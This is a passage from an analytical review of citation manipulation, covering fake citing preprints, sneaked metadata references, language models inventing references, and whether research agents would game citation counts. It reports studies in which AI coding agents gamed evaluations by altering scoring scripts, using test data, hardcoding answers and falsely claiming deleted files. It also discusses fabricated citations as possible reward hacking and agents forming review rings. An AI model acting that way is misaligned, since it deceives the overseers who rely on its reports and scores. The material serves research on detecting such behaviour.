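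Yuze Hao of Inner Mongolia University gained the most from that list. Liebel examined the 91 citations to one of Hao's conference papers and found that only four came from papers published by the two main professional societies in computing. The rest came from preprint servers. Fifteen came from fake papers on SSRN, a server owned by Elsevier, and Liebel quickly found the genuine papers they were plagiarised from. SSRN has since removed all 15. Liebel also opened every arXiv paper that supposedly cited Hao and found no reference to him in any. It is unclear how those citations arose.

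Hao denies any involvement. He says he noticed abnormal citations in November 2025, closed his Google Scholar profile and asked the servers to retract the papers. He suspects that somebody impersonated him. A postgraduate student in Sydney, whom the first fake paper also cited often, denied responsibility too and asked SSRN to remove the paper. Nobody has established who uploaded the papers.

The denials are plausible because anyone can post a paper that cites someone else. Liebel pointed out that someone could automate this to give a colleague fake citations and make them look dishonest. When authors cite their own work or trade citations, the citing author is at least known. A fake preprint shows who received the citations, but not who was behind them.

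The discovery also depended on luck. The fake paper had kept a citation to O'Brien's work, so it appeared in her search results. If the manipulator had removed that citation, she might never have seen the paper.

### References that exist only in metadata

Sneaked references are added to a genuine article's record when the publisher registers it with Crossref, so they don't require a fake paper. In *Sneaked references*, Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2023) report discovering the method through an article that had 107 citations but only 62 downloads after less than two months online. Most of the citations came from three journals of the Indian publisher Technoscience Academy, but the articles recorded as citing it did not mention it.

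They then compared the reference lists of 3,506 articles in these journals with the lists in Crossref. For 230 articles, Crossref listed more references than the article contained. The extra references totaled 5,978, an average of 26 per article. One article had seven references, but Crossref listed those seven and 40 unrelated ones. Dimensions, a database that uses Crossref, recorded 13 references for this article, all of them sneaked, so the authors it actually cited received no credit for it in Dimensions.

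Carelessness probably explains some of the surplus. For one article, the publisher had registered the same 27 references four times. But carelessness is unlikely to explain why two scholars gained 3,103 and 1,564 citations. One of the publisher's own journals gained another 826. These figures don't show who added the references.

The effect on citation counts was smaller than the Crossref figures suggest. Dimensions had at least 1,016 extra references, fewer than Crossref, because it failed to match many of the sneaked references to a publication. It was also missing at least 24,712 genuine references from the same journals, so ordinary errors distorted its data much more than sneaked references did. *Detection of metadata manipulations* (2025), a later study of the same problem, says that nobody knows how common sneaked references are elsewhere and that they may be very rare.

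### A surge that nobody intended

Citation counts can also rise because mass-produced papers cite work that their authors have no interest in. In 2026 Peter Degen investigated an unexpected surge in citations to an older epidemiology paper and traced it to formulaic papers written with the help of AI, though nobody had been trying to raise the older paper's citation count.

Large public health datasets make such papers easy to produce, since an author can repeat one analysis for a different disease, country or age group. If the template cites a paper for its method, every new version cites it too. Two hundred versions would give that paper 200 citations, even if none of their authors had read it.

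The authors want publications and may have a valid reason for the reference, so this is not citation manipulation. But the citation count still becomes a worse measure of the older paper's influence. The reward models that Tong and Kale and their colleagues trained on citation counts could not distinguish such a surge from real scientific interest. The case also weakens any accusation based only on a sudden rise in citations, including one against a scientist who denies causing it.

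### The cost of a citing paper

Ibrahim and colleagues paid $6 per citation, and the larger package would have brought the price down to $5. The review that raised the impact factor of *Cell Transplantation* cost about $2.50 per citation in publication fees, but its authors also had to write it. The $6 price dates from 2023, soon after language models became widely available, and it includes the seller's profit and the cost of getting papers into journals.

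*Traxia* estimates that a literature synthesis by an AI agent costs $2 to $20. If the text contains 50 planted references, each costs 4 to 40 cents to produce. The mill charged $6, which is 15 to 150 times as much, although the comparison is rough because it leaves out the cost of publication.

Language models have probably improved the quality of fake papers aimed at Google Scholar more than they have reduced the effort of making them. Labbé's nonsense papers already took little effort to produce in 2010 and worked well enough on the index. A language model can produce a fake that also looks normal to a person who opens it, such as the copy of O'Brien's preprint. Language models should save more work when the target is a journal, because someone has to write a manuscript that an editor might accept. However, editors and reviewers still take time, and many journals charge fees that stay the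 same however the manuscript was written.

Sneaked references took almost no work to produce long before language models, because the article already exists and adding 40 lines to a file is easy. The obstacle is that only someone who can alter the publisher's data can add them.

### Agents that can publish at will

An agent that can publish whatever it writes doesn't need a mill, a partner or a reviewer's cooperation. It can write a set of papers that all cite one another. If there are n papers, each receives n − 1 citations:

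*total citations = n × (n − 1)*

If every paper in a set cites all the others, twenty papers produce 20 × 19 = 380 citations and an h-index of 19, the same figures the fictional author reached in Google Scholar. A hundred papers produce 9,900 citations and an h-index of 99. At $2 to $20 per paper, those hundred would cost $200 to $2,000, or about 2 to 20 cents per citation. The cost per citation falls as the set grows because each new paper adds citations both to and from all the others.

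Traxia's discount on self-citation would reduce each paper's 99 citations to 9.9 and the h-index to 9, but only if the platform could link the papers' authors to one another. A manipulator can easily use a new name for each paper where nobody checks identities, as the invented authors on SSRN show.

A limit on publication is harder to avoid. In ASCollab, an agent that wanted to fill the archive with citing papers would have to get them past reviewers. A platform that combined AgentRxiv's open publishing with ASCollab's citation counts would be much easier to manipulate than either. To prevent this, the platform could let agents post freely but count only citations from papers that had passed review. Citations from honest papers would then not count until those papers passed review, and agents would have more reason to learn what reviewers reward.

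Some gaps in human publishing are easy to close on a new platform. A platform can subtract a paper's citations when it deletes the paper, which Google Scholar failed to do with citations from Authorea. It can also extract references from the text instead of accepting a separate list from the agent. That would stop sneaked references, but an agent could respond by adding a sentence for every work it wants to cite. The platform would then have to judge whether each sentence belongs there, the same problem editors have with padded reference lists.

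If a platform automatically suspends any agent that receives suspicious citations, a competitor can get an agent suspended by publishing a few dozen papers that cite it. It is safer to remove the suspicious citations and leave the recipient's other credit alone. A manipulator then cannot use planted citations to benefit itself or harm anyone else.

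## How language models invent and select references

Most of the practices described so far begin with somebody who wants citations, but language models can distort citations without such a person. They write references to works that do not exist, and different models tend to choose the same works when they cite real ones.

An invented reference appears in an article but names a work that does not exist. It is almost the reverse of a sneaked reference, which names a real work but is missing from the citing article.

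### Invented references in published papers

Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, and his colleagues published the largest count of fabricated citations in a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They audited 2,471,758 biomedical papers from an open archive, dated January 2023 to February 2026, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had an identifier from PubMed, a database of medical literature.

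CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how software retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the reference as printed. If the two differed, filters removed false alarms, and the software searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classified a reference as fabricated if none of the four contained the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but the identifier was wrong.

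They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Invented references were rare overall, at about one in 24,000 of those checked, but the number per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 57 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Over the same period, the share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 to 1 in 277.

The true number is probably higher. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so many invented references may be among the 28.5 million that the team could not check. In an interview for a Chinese business newspaper, Topaz told Lin Zichen (2026) that the system was 91% accurate when independent human reviewers checked its results. The team did not estimate how many invented references it missed.

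The audit also could not determine the cause. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024. Topaz points out that language models came into wide use from late 2022 through 2023, and that biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days to appear. He encountered one likely route himself when a chatbot he used to polish a commentary inserted a nonexistent reference. He missed it when he checked the list, but the journal's editor noticed it. Paper mills may account for other cases. Topaz described 11 papers that one journal published within a year, with two recurring authors and 15 invented references on several unrelated subjects.

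Review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other articles. Reviews have longer reference lists, which could explain some or all of the difference. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

Computer science papers also contain invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references in the proceedings of a computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

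*Testing Our Foundations* also shows how easily such counts can go wrong. The researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30 as invented. One of the 30 had the title and venue of a real paper, but every author was wrong and no paper in the proceedings started on the given page. It could count as an invented reference or a badly garbled real one, depending on the definition.

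### Why an invented reference rarely raises a count

A citation database counts a citation by matching a reference to the cited paper's record. An invented reference normally has no record to match, so nobody gets credit for it. Anyone trying to raise a citation count has to cite a real work, as buyers and sellers of citations do.

Loose title matching can cause an invented reference to be counted as a citation of a real work. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe how Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, who helped discover sneaked references, that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference, but its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, and Google Scholar had apparently treated the two as the same work.

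A nonexistent work can accumulate citations. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay discusses one with 43 citations in Google Scholar and points out that such references existed before language models. Once a few papers contain the same reference, later authors may copy it without looking for the work. Topaz warns that invented references could also enter the training data of future models, which might then reproduce them.

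When loose matching assigns credit, the credit probably goes to scientists who are already well known. Topaz found that invented references often carry the names of real, respected researchers in the right field, because those names make a reference plausible. Nobody appears to have measured how many citations scientists have gained this way.

An invented reference therefore mainly makes a text look better supported than it is. In the worst paper Topaz described, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented. A writer can benefit without anyone's citation count changing if the people or models judging the text do not look up the references.

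### Are invented references reward hacking?

Developers usually train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training often rewards answers that people or other models prefer. If these evaluators favor answers with sources but do not check them, an invented reference earns as much reward as a real one. Inventing references would then be a form of reward hacking, in which the proxy is the appearance of support and the goal is actual support.

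The usual, simpler explanation is that the model does not know a suitable work and produces something plausible instead. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to distinguish the two explanations. He preregistered the study by publishing his predictions and analysis methods before collecting any answers.

Naboulsi wrote 900 questions that ask for sources in US federal case law, science and medicine. They are of three kinds, with 300 questions each:

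- Some concern well-known works, which a capable model should be able to recall.
- Others concern obscure works with between 2 and 49 citations, which exist but which a model has probably not memorised.
- The rest concern works that do not exist, so any work offered as an answer must be invented. Naboulsi searched several databases to make sure of this.

He gave the questions to twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. They came from three families of openly available models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each family included the base model and one checkpoint from each of three stages of post-training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The third stage produces the finished model.

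Each checkpoint answered every question four times, each time with a different prompt. One prompt contained only the question, and another also requested at least two academic citations. A third told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The last asked for a long, thorough answer without mentioning sources. The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. Naboulsi counted an answer as containing fabrication if at least one citation was invented.

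Requesting citations had opposite effects on the two groups of models. Among base models, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, a change of −8.3 percentage points before rounding. Among post-trained models it rose from 34.2% to 73.7%, a change of +39.5 points. The gap between these changes is the study's main result:

*39.5 − (−8.3) = 47.8 percentage points*

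The gap was between 42 and 49 points in all three subject areas, so no single area produced it. Base models rarely cited anything and mostly stopped citing altogether when asked for sources, so the fall among them is not evidence of greater care.

Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B. When the prompt requested citations, the share of this model's answers with invented citations rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, an increase much like that of a post-trained model. Naboulsi does not know why. With all fifteen checkpoints, the gap between the groups was 41.5 points, and the increase among post-trained models was almost unchanged at 39.8 points.

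### The length control and the failed prediction

A request for citations may simply lead to a longer answer with more room for mistakes. The prompt for a long answer tests this. Post-trained models invented a citation in about 45% of answers when asked for a long answer and about 74% when asked for citations, so length alone does not explain the increase.

The number of citations explains more of the effect. An answer with five citations has more chances to include an invented one than an answer with two. In the analysis of fifteen checkpoints, the interaction between post-training and the request for citations had an odds ratio of 6.75, where 1 would mean no interaction. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced the ratio to 2.28, so much of the effect comes from post-trained models citing more when asked.

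Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase invention most for obscure works. A model can't recall an obscure paper any more than it can recall one that doesn't exist, but for the obscure paper, the right answer would have been a real citation. He thought invention would be most tempting in this case, so a larger increase there would have suggested a cause beyond missing knowledge.

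The prediction failed because invented citations increased about as steeply for well-known works as for obscure ones. For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for finished ones. In the original test, the odds grew 9% faster for obscure works with each stage of training, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a larger test with fifteen checkpoints, they grew 7% more slowly. The original test had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi expected, and the larger one had an 83% chance, so the larger test is stronger evidence against the prediction.

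The timing of the increase also fits the reward explanation poorly. Most of it occurred by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which models imitate examples. The later stages, which use preferences and rewards, added much less. A model could learn from the examples that good answers contain references, without any reward for producing them.

### Why the answer is "possibly, but not proven"

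Naboulsi found that an evaluator that does not check references would favour the models that invent more of them. He trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, with no information about whether the cited works existed. For a family of models not seen in training, it preferred the finished model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs.

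This preference depended almost entirely on the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the preference fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. A careless evaluator that counts sources would therefore encourage models to cite more, whether or not the sources are real. However, the experiment does not show what the developers of these models actually rewarded.

Naboulsi answers his own question with "possibly, but not proven". When asked for sources, post-trained models behave as reward hacking would predict, but simple instruction-following would produce the same behavior. A model trained to follow instructions will try to supply two citations if the user asks for two. If it learned of no suitable works in training and cannot search for any, it may invent some, even if no evaluator ever rewarded invented references.

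Naboulsi could estimate how well the models did on the true goal, but he could not observe the rewards used to train them. To establish the cause, a developer would have to change the reward. For example, they could train two copies of a model, rewarding one for every citation and the other only for citations to works that exist. If the first copy invented many more references, the reward would be the likely cause.

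The direction of the effect is well supported, but the percentages and its exact size are uncertain because Naboulsi used a language model with web search to decide which citations were invented. In a sample he labelled by hand, 78% of the citations the procedure classified as invented really were, but no second person checked his labels. He also had to correct the procedure because databases had wrongly confirmed many invented citations. Without the correction, the main result would be 33.5 points instead of 47.8.

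A classifier trained on the internal activity of one of the smaller models could usually distinguish invented citations from real ones. Given a random citation of each kind, it picked out the invented one 89% of the time. A second classifier, trained to distinguish true statements from false ones in general, did no better than chance on citations, and Naboulsi does not conclude that the model knew which citations were fake.

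These results may not apply to research agents that use larger models and search the literature. Search helps, but Naboulsi cites earlier research in which commercial legal tools that searched a database before answering still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases. A platform for agents could easily reject references that match no known work, but this check would not address which real works the agents choose to cite.

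### Which real papers models choose

A model's choice of references is hard to study under ordinary conditions because it depends on what a search returns and on how famous the authors and journals are. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed these influences in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. All had between 50 and 500 citations, so none was obscure or a classic.

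The researchers kept each paper's title and abstract. They replaced the authors' names with an invented surname, assigned a random year, and hid the journal and the citation count. Each of 120 prompts included 30 randomly chosen papers. In half of the prompts, the researchers asked for a short literature review, and in the other half for an argument in favour of a position, with at most ten of the papers as references. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic completed the same prompts.

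The limit of ten forced the models to be selective. In trials without a limit, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random ones. The researchers discarded invented references, which averaged at most 1.2% of any model's citations, so the results cover only citations of real papers.

### The null model

Some papers will receive more citations than others even if a language model has no preferences. To find out how many more, Alemohammad and colleagues used a null model, a statistical estimate of the citations papers would receive without the influence under study. Bibliometricians generally use null models to look for manipulation, but Alemohammad and colleagues used theirs to study language models' preference for certain papers.

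For each prompt, the researchers randomly drew as many papers from the same panel as the language model had cited. They repeated this 150 times for the whole set of prompts. The result describes what the model would have done if it had no preference among the papers.

A model that cites ten papers in every review makes 1,200 citations in total. Each paper appears in about 30 panels and should be cited in a third of them, or 10 times on average. By chance, some papers appear in more panels or are drawn more often. In the null model, the 12 most cited papers, a tenth of the total, therefore received 15.6% of the citations instead of exactly 10%, or about 16 citations each.

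With the actual models, the top tenth of papers received 23.3% to 30.2% of the citations, or about 23 to 30 citations per paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest share and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. More capable models generally concentrated their citations more, with several exceptions.

The papers at the other end are even harder to explain by chance. An indifferent model has a 1 in 4 chance of seeing a given paper in a panel and a 1 in 3 chance of choosing it from there, so it cites the paper in 1 of 12 prompts on average. The chance of never citing it in 120 prompts is:

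*(11 ÷ 12)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.00003*

Under random selection, it should almost never happen that even one of the 120 papers appears in panels without ever being cited. In 4,000 random simulations, this never happened to more than one paper. Each actual model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited.

### Agreement between companies

The eleven models largely preferred the same papers. The researchers calculated how much more or less often each model cited each paper than the null model did. These differences correlated at 0.77 to 0.83 on average between models from the same company, and at 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies. Using models from several companies therefore adds less variety than one might expect.

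The models also agreed on individual papers. Of the papers on offer, 2.5% were cited by all eleven models and 19% by none. If each model had independently cited a third of the papers, about 5 in a million would have been cited by all eleven and about 1% by none.

Alemohammad and colleagues tested whether mixing models would eliminate the excess similarity between reference lists. An equal mixture of all eleven models removed 28% of it. The best mixture they found removed 45%, mostly by excluding the models with the strongest preferences. The best single model removed 40%.

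The models responded mainly to what the papers were about. They favoured papers on the core methods of knowledge distillation and neglected papers on applications, such as one on 3D object detection. When the researchers gave each title and abstract another paper's surname, year and position in the panels, GPT-5 mini's preferences moved almost completely with the text. Its preferences also hardly changed when other models paraphrased the abstracts.

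The two remaining explanations are that the models learned scientists' citation habits from their training data or that they arrived at a similar idea of what a citable paper is like. They could also have recognised some of the papers from their content, since all 120 were public. The invented surnames had a small effect too, although they contained no information about the papers. Together with the years, they accounted for about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences.

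If the favoured topics are fairly stable, authors can exploit them. Changing the wording of an abstract would do little, but describing an applied project as a general method might win citations from many models. Nobody has tested whether this works.

### Comparison with experts

To test whether any competent reader would favour the same papers as the models, eight researchers who knew the field chose references from the same panels under the same limit, completing 53 of the 120 prompts. The top tenth of papers received 18.9% of the researchers' citations, almost exactly the 18.7% expected by chance for this smaller set. On the same 53 prompts, the models' figures ranged from 24.5% to 31.9%.

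The experts only selected papers, while the models also had to write a text around them. This difference does not explain the result, because the concentration remained, with shares of 22.9% to 34.5%, when the researchers asked the models for only a list of references.

The small number of experts is a more serious weakness. One expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the study largely compares eleven models with one person. The result held when the researchers excluded this person, but few prompts then remained. The experts may also have had preferences too weak for the test to detect. The researchers estimate that these could be up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's, but they do not present this figure as a formal confidence limit.

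The experiment also does not show that scientists spread their citations more evenly in practice. Human citations are highly concentrated, partly because readers notice famous authors and papers that others have cited. Alemohammad and colleagues hid this information and found that models still concentrate their citations. Other audits cited in their paper found that models favour prominent and prestigious work when they choose references freely. In ordinary use, both tendencies could operate together.

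### When model-written papers join the pool

Research agents will increasingly choose among papers that other agents wrote. To simulate this, the researchers ran eleven more rounds with eight models from OpenAI and Google. They left out Anthropic's models, which could not keep to the ten-reference limit over many rounds. After each round, they added the 120 new papers to the collection, which grew from 120 to 1,440. The panels were still random.

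Concentration is harder to judge in a growing collection, because even random choices become more uneven when each paper appears less often. In the null model, the share of citations going to the top tenth of papers rose from 15.6% in the first round to 29.1% in the last, an increase that had nothing to do with preferences. The language models reached 31.1% to 40.3% in the last round, so they exceeded chance, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

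The real papers became both more and less successful. When one appeared in a panel, its average chance of being cited rose from 33% to 63%, and to 92% with the model that favoured real papers most. But by the last round a panel contained only about 2.5 real papers:

*30 × 120 ÷ 1,440 = 2.5*

As a result, the share of all citations going to the 120 real papers fell from 100% to 15.6%. This figure matches the earlier null-model figure only by coincidence.

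Competition explains part of the rise in the first figure. A favoured paper is more likely to get one of the ten places if the panel contains few other favoured papers. The researchers confirmed this by comparing panels from the same round that happened to contain different numbers of real papers. For the most sensitive model, each additional real paper lowered another real paper's chance of selection by about 3 percentage points. The effect was in the same direction for all eight models but was not statistically significant for two.

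When model-written papers first joined the pool, the models cited them about as often as real ones, so a general preference for human writing does not explain the rise. The models cited later generations of model-written papers less often, perhaps because each generation was based on panels with fewer real papers.

The correlation between the models' citation rates was also much lower for model-written papers (0.20) than for real ones (0.68). Each model still concentrated its citations, but the papers it cited most varied by model. A platform with agents from many companies might therefore spread its citations over more agent-written papers than a network like ASCollab, where every agent runs on the same model.

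### Concentration without agreement

All of these results come from one topic in computer science and two kinds of short text. The models received randomly chosen papers instead of searching for them, and no human author decided which references to keep. Being cited also did not make a paper more likely to appear in later panels, but on an actual platform it probably would. If a search engine ranks papers by citations, papers that gain citations early will appear more often and collect still more.

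The experiment still shows that language models can concentrate citations on the same papers without agreeing to do so. The models worked separately, could not see one another's choices and had no reward for citing particular papers. The author names were invented, so no model could have been returning a favour. A citation cartel needs members who gain from citing one another, but these models repeatedly cited the same papers because they had similar preferences and had read the same abstracts.

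If a developer tests for a citation cartel by removing citation rewards from a network of agents, the agents' shared preferences may still keep citations concentrated. Only concentration above that baseline would suggest that agents are trading citations, and a detector that ignored the baseline could flag agents that merely have similar preferences.

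## Whether research agents would manipulate citations

Scientists have manipulated citations where their careers depended on citation figures and padding a reference list was easier than doing better research. By analogy, a research agent is likely to manipulate citations under four conditions:

- Its developers train or select it on a measure that citations can raise.
- It can influence who cites it.
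- Manipulation costs it less than better research.
- Nothing in its training or surroundings makes manipulation costly.

Whether these conditions hold depends on how a system works, not on whether its agents resemble scientists, so the argument's predictions differ between systems. If one condition fails, the argument is no reason to expect manipulation, though language models' shared preferences could still concentrate citations on a few papers.

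### Whether citations can act as a reward

Few developers, if any, reward research agents for actual citations. The idea-writing models trained on citation data are rewarded for predicted citations, and ASCollab displays citation counts but doesn't reward agents for them. *Traxia* would tie an agent's privileges to its h-index, but only parts of the system exist.

Human scientists may take years to cite a paper, and by then developers will probably have replaced the model that wrote it. This makes human citations very hard to train on, but agents can respond to one another's papers within a single run. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, an environment where six agents publish papers in a shared archive and build on one another's findings. A run lasts 300 "ticks", and every active agent gives one response per tick. Station does not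 reward citations, but a developer could count them in such an archive long before the run ended.

Another objection is that many agents do not persist between tasks, so they would not be there to benefit from later citations. In Station, an agent can stay for at most 150 ticks. However, a new agent running on the same model can inherit a departed agent's name, private notes and research identity. Noesis III, for example, can read the notes of Noesis I and Noesis II. A departing agent can also write the instructions that define its successor's role. If citations brought a benefit, agents could use these notes and instructions to advise their successors to cite earlier papers from the same lineage.

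*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) lists three other things that can carry over between runs: a library of reusable routines, a population of scored solutions and a condensed summary of past work. Agents may even connect runs in ways nobody planned. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026), the coding agent Claude Code worked on a task repeatedly and twice saved unrequested advice for "future runs on this repo". The advice had no effect only because no later run used the same directory.

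Agents also have no careers, and nobody has shown that they want recognition. But a scientific career is partly a process of selection, because universities keep some people and not others. Developers can select agents too, and selection can spread a habit whether or not anyone wants its results.

### How selection spreads a habit without intent

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories that compete to publish and never cheat. Each laboratory has a level of power, which is its chance of recognising a true hypothesis, and a level of effort. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Only 10% of new hypotheses are true, and the laboratories can publish a new finding only if it is positive.

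After every time step, the simulation draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest, then draws ten again and lets the most successful found a new one. The new laboratory copies its founder's methods, with occasional small random changes. When statistical power was fixed at 0.8 and effort could change, effort fell and false discoveries rose.

The model's equations explain why. At the starting effort of 75, a laboratory begins a study in 62.5% of time steps and has a false positive rate of 5%:

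*0.625 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.078 publications per step*

At the minimum effort of 1, it begins a study in every step and has a false positive rate of 67%:

*1 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.67) = 0.68 publications per step*

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one, but about 88% of its positive findings are false, compared with 36% for the careful one. Poor methods spread without any laboratory deciding to become careless, because laboratories differ, the differences affect which ones succeed, and new laboratories inherit the methods of successful ones.

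Smaldino and McElreath also tried a severe deterrent, in which a laboratory lost 100 times the value of a publication when its result failed to replicate. Effort still eventually fell to a very low level, even when half of all studies were replications, because some careless laboratories escaped replication and those were the ones that produced new laboratories. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) later rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error that had affected one set of simulations but did not change the conclusions.

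The same process could operate on citations. Suppose a developer runs 100 agents, keeps the 50 most cited after each round and replaces the others with copies of the survivors. Ten of the original agents have instructions or notes that lead them to cite their own earlier papers a little more often. If the agents are otherwise equally cited, the number with this habit grows to 20, 40, 80 and then 100 over four rounds, though neither the developer nor any agent intended it.

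This would happen more slowly if the agents differed in the quality of their research, and selection would have no effect if the agents were identical. *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, a 2019 follow-up to the original model, attributes the decline to bottlenecks in hiring and promotion combined with measures that people can exploit. The developer could loosen the bottleneck by selecting less severely, for example by choosing the surviving agents at random from all those above a modest standard.

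A more fundamental objection is that selection can also favour good work. Smaldino and McElreath assumed that effort does not help a laboratory choose better hypotheses. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) instead assumed that more effort raises the share of true hypotheses from 1% towards 25%. Careful laboratories then had more true results to publish, and in the simulations effort rose while false positives stayed rare. If every laboratory had a 25% share without any effort, effort collapsed as it had in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Low effort also remained stable in the new model, so a population could end up careful or careless depending on where it started.

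By the same logic, selecting the most cited agents could improve research if careful work attracted enough citations. But a laboratory in these models cannot be both careful and careless, while an agent can write an excellent paper and still add five needless references to its own work. Selection could therefore favour both good research and citation manipulation.

### Whether agents can influence who cites them

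An agent that writes its own reference lists can always cite itself. It needs partners or some power over others to get their citations, and it might rarely meet a willing partner in a large network.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li et al., 2026) examined a similar question by simulating conferences where rings of reviewers gave one another's papers the top score. In a pool of 10,000 reviewers with random assignment, a ring of 20 got 0.243% of its papers accepted because of these scores. When the conference granted 30% of members' requests to review an ally's paper, the figure was 71.0%.

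A large pool offers little protection in the second case because a paper has many allies who can ask to review it. If a paper has m allies outside its own author and the conference grants each request with probability π, the chance that at least one ally reviews it is at least:

*1 − (1 − π)ᵐ*

If 19 allies each make a request with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁹ = 0.865, regardless of how many other reviewers there are. Citations are even less protected, because authors choose their references freely. An agent that wants to cite an ally only needs to find the ally's paper and a reason to mention it.

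Li and colleagues used simple numerical agents for these calculations, but they also ran 90 smaller conferences with the language models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. Each conference had 50 agents, and most included two rings of five. Ring members raised their allies' scores in 83% to 100% of the cases where they could. But the experimenters had created most of the rings and explicitly offered this option, so the figures measure how willing the agents were to join the scheme, not how likely they were to invent it.

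### Whether manipulation is cheaper than better research

Doing better research may also take little effort for software. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 12 hours to improve machine-learning models for scientific tasks. On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one agent beat the best published result in a run that the auditors did not flag for misconduct. An agent that can beat published results legitimately has less reason to manipulate its score.

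However, most of the improvements came from routine engineering, such as tuning settings or enlarging a model. Producing research that others want to build on appears to be harder. In Station, Du and Chung asked an author of a paper on one of the tasks to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings. The author rated 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and considered them too focused on minor details. Adding a needless reference is easier because it takes only one line.

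The relative effort of gaming and honest work can also change during a project. Early on, an agent may find many honest ways to improve its score, but these become harder to find as the work continues. Askarbekuly and colleagues observed an agent turn to memorised answers at about this stage.

### How research agents have gamed other measures

Before creating the protected version of their benchmark, Zhong and colleagues ran a pilot on 12 scientific tasks. They gave an agent each task's original paper, code and data and asked it to improve the reported score. On five tasks they found severe gaming of the evaluation, which they divide into four categories:

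- **Selective reporting:** the agent tested its model on a favourable part of the test data and reported this as the main result.
- **Test-set contamination:** the agent used information from the test data to choose or adjust its model.
- **Metric manipulation:** the agent altered the evaluation script, invented its own way of scoring or claimed that the official measure was wrong.
- **Direct hardcoding:** the agent wrote final answers into its program, copied earlier predictions or falsely claimed that it had accidentally deleted legitimate model files.

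Zhong and colleagues point out that gaming need not involve malicious intent. Many of the original projects lacked a clear measure or a fixed split between training and test data, and an agent searching hard for a better score will find these gaps. The pilot covered too few tasks to estimate how common gaming is elsewhere.

In the protected version, the agent could not see the test data. A second agent calculated the score, and a third audited the work. The auditors flagged none of the runs. This result is fairly credible because they caught every known case of cheating from the pilot. But withholding the test data removed many of the opportunities to cheat, so the result does not mean that the agents had become more honest.

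Askarbekuly and colleagues compared two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, under the same instructions. Each agent made three attempts to write a program that identifies Quran verses in error-filled speech transcripts. An attempt lasted up to an hour or 30 experiments, and the agent kept a change only if it improved the score. The agents worked on the same recordings that determined the score, and the error reports included the correct verses.

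Both agents devised the same general method, and after 13 experiments Codex was only modestly ahead. Claude then stopped, refusing to add special rules for individual recordings. Codex continued and reduced its average error score to 0.007, compared with Claude's 0.078. Codex's programs contained 19 to 41 hardcoded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program matched a particular garbled transcript to its answer.

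Askarbekuly and colleagues call Claude a "generalizer" and Codex a "metric-maximizer", but only to describe these runs. The instructions did not prohibit memorising answers. Claude inferred that restriction and Codex did not, so a developer cannot rely on every model to infer a rule that the instructions omit.

In a second study, the researchers held back 107 of the 258 recordings for testing, told the agents they had done so, removed the correct answers from the error reports and separated the runs from one another. The hardcoding disappeared. Codex's programs also identified and divided verses in the new recordings slightly better than Claude's, so the earlier memorisation had not replaced a good general method. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the study cannot show which mattered most, and three runs per agent on one task are a small sample.

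In both projects the experimenters told the agents to improve a number. Agents told to raise their citation counts might behave similarly, but an agent that merely sees its count in a registry, as in ASCollab, has much less reason to. Neither project tested the actions that citation manipulation requires, such as adding references or publishing extra papers.

### Whether honest training would prevent it

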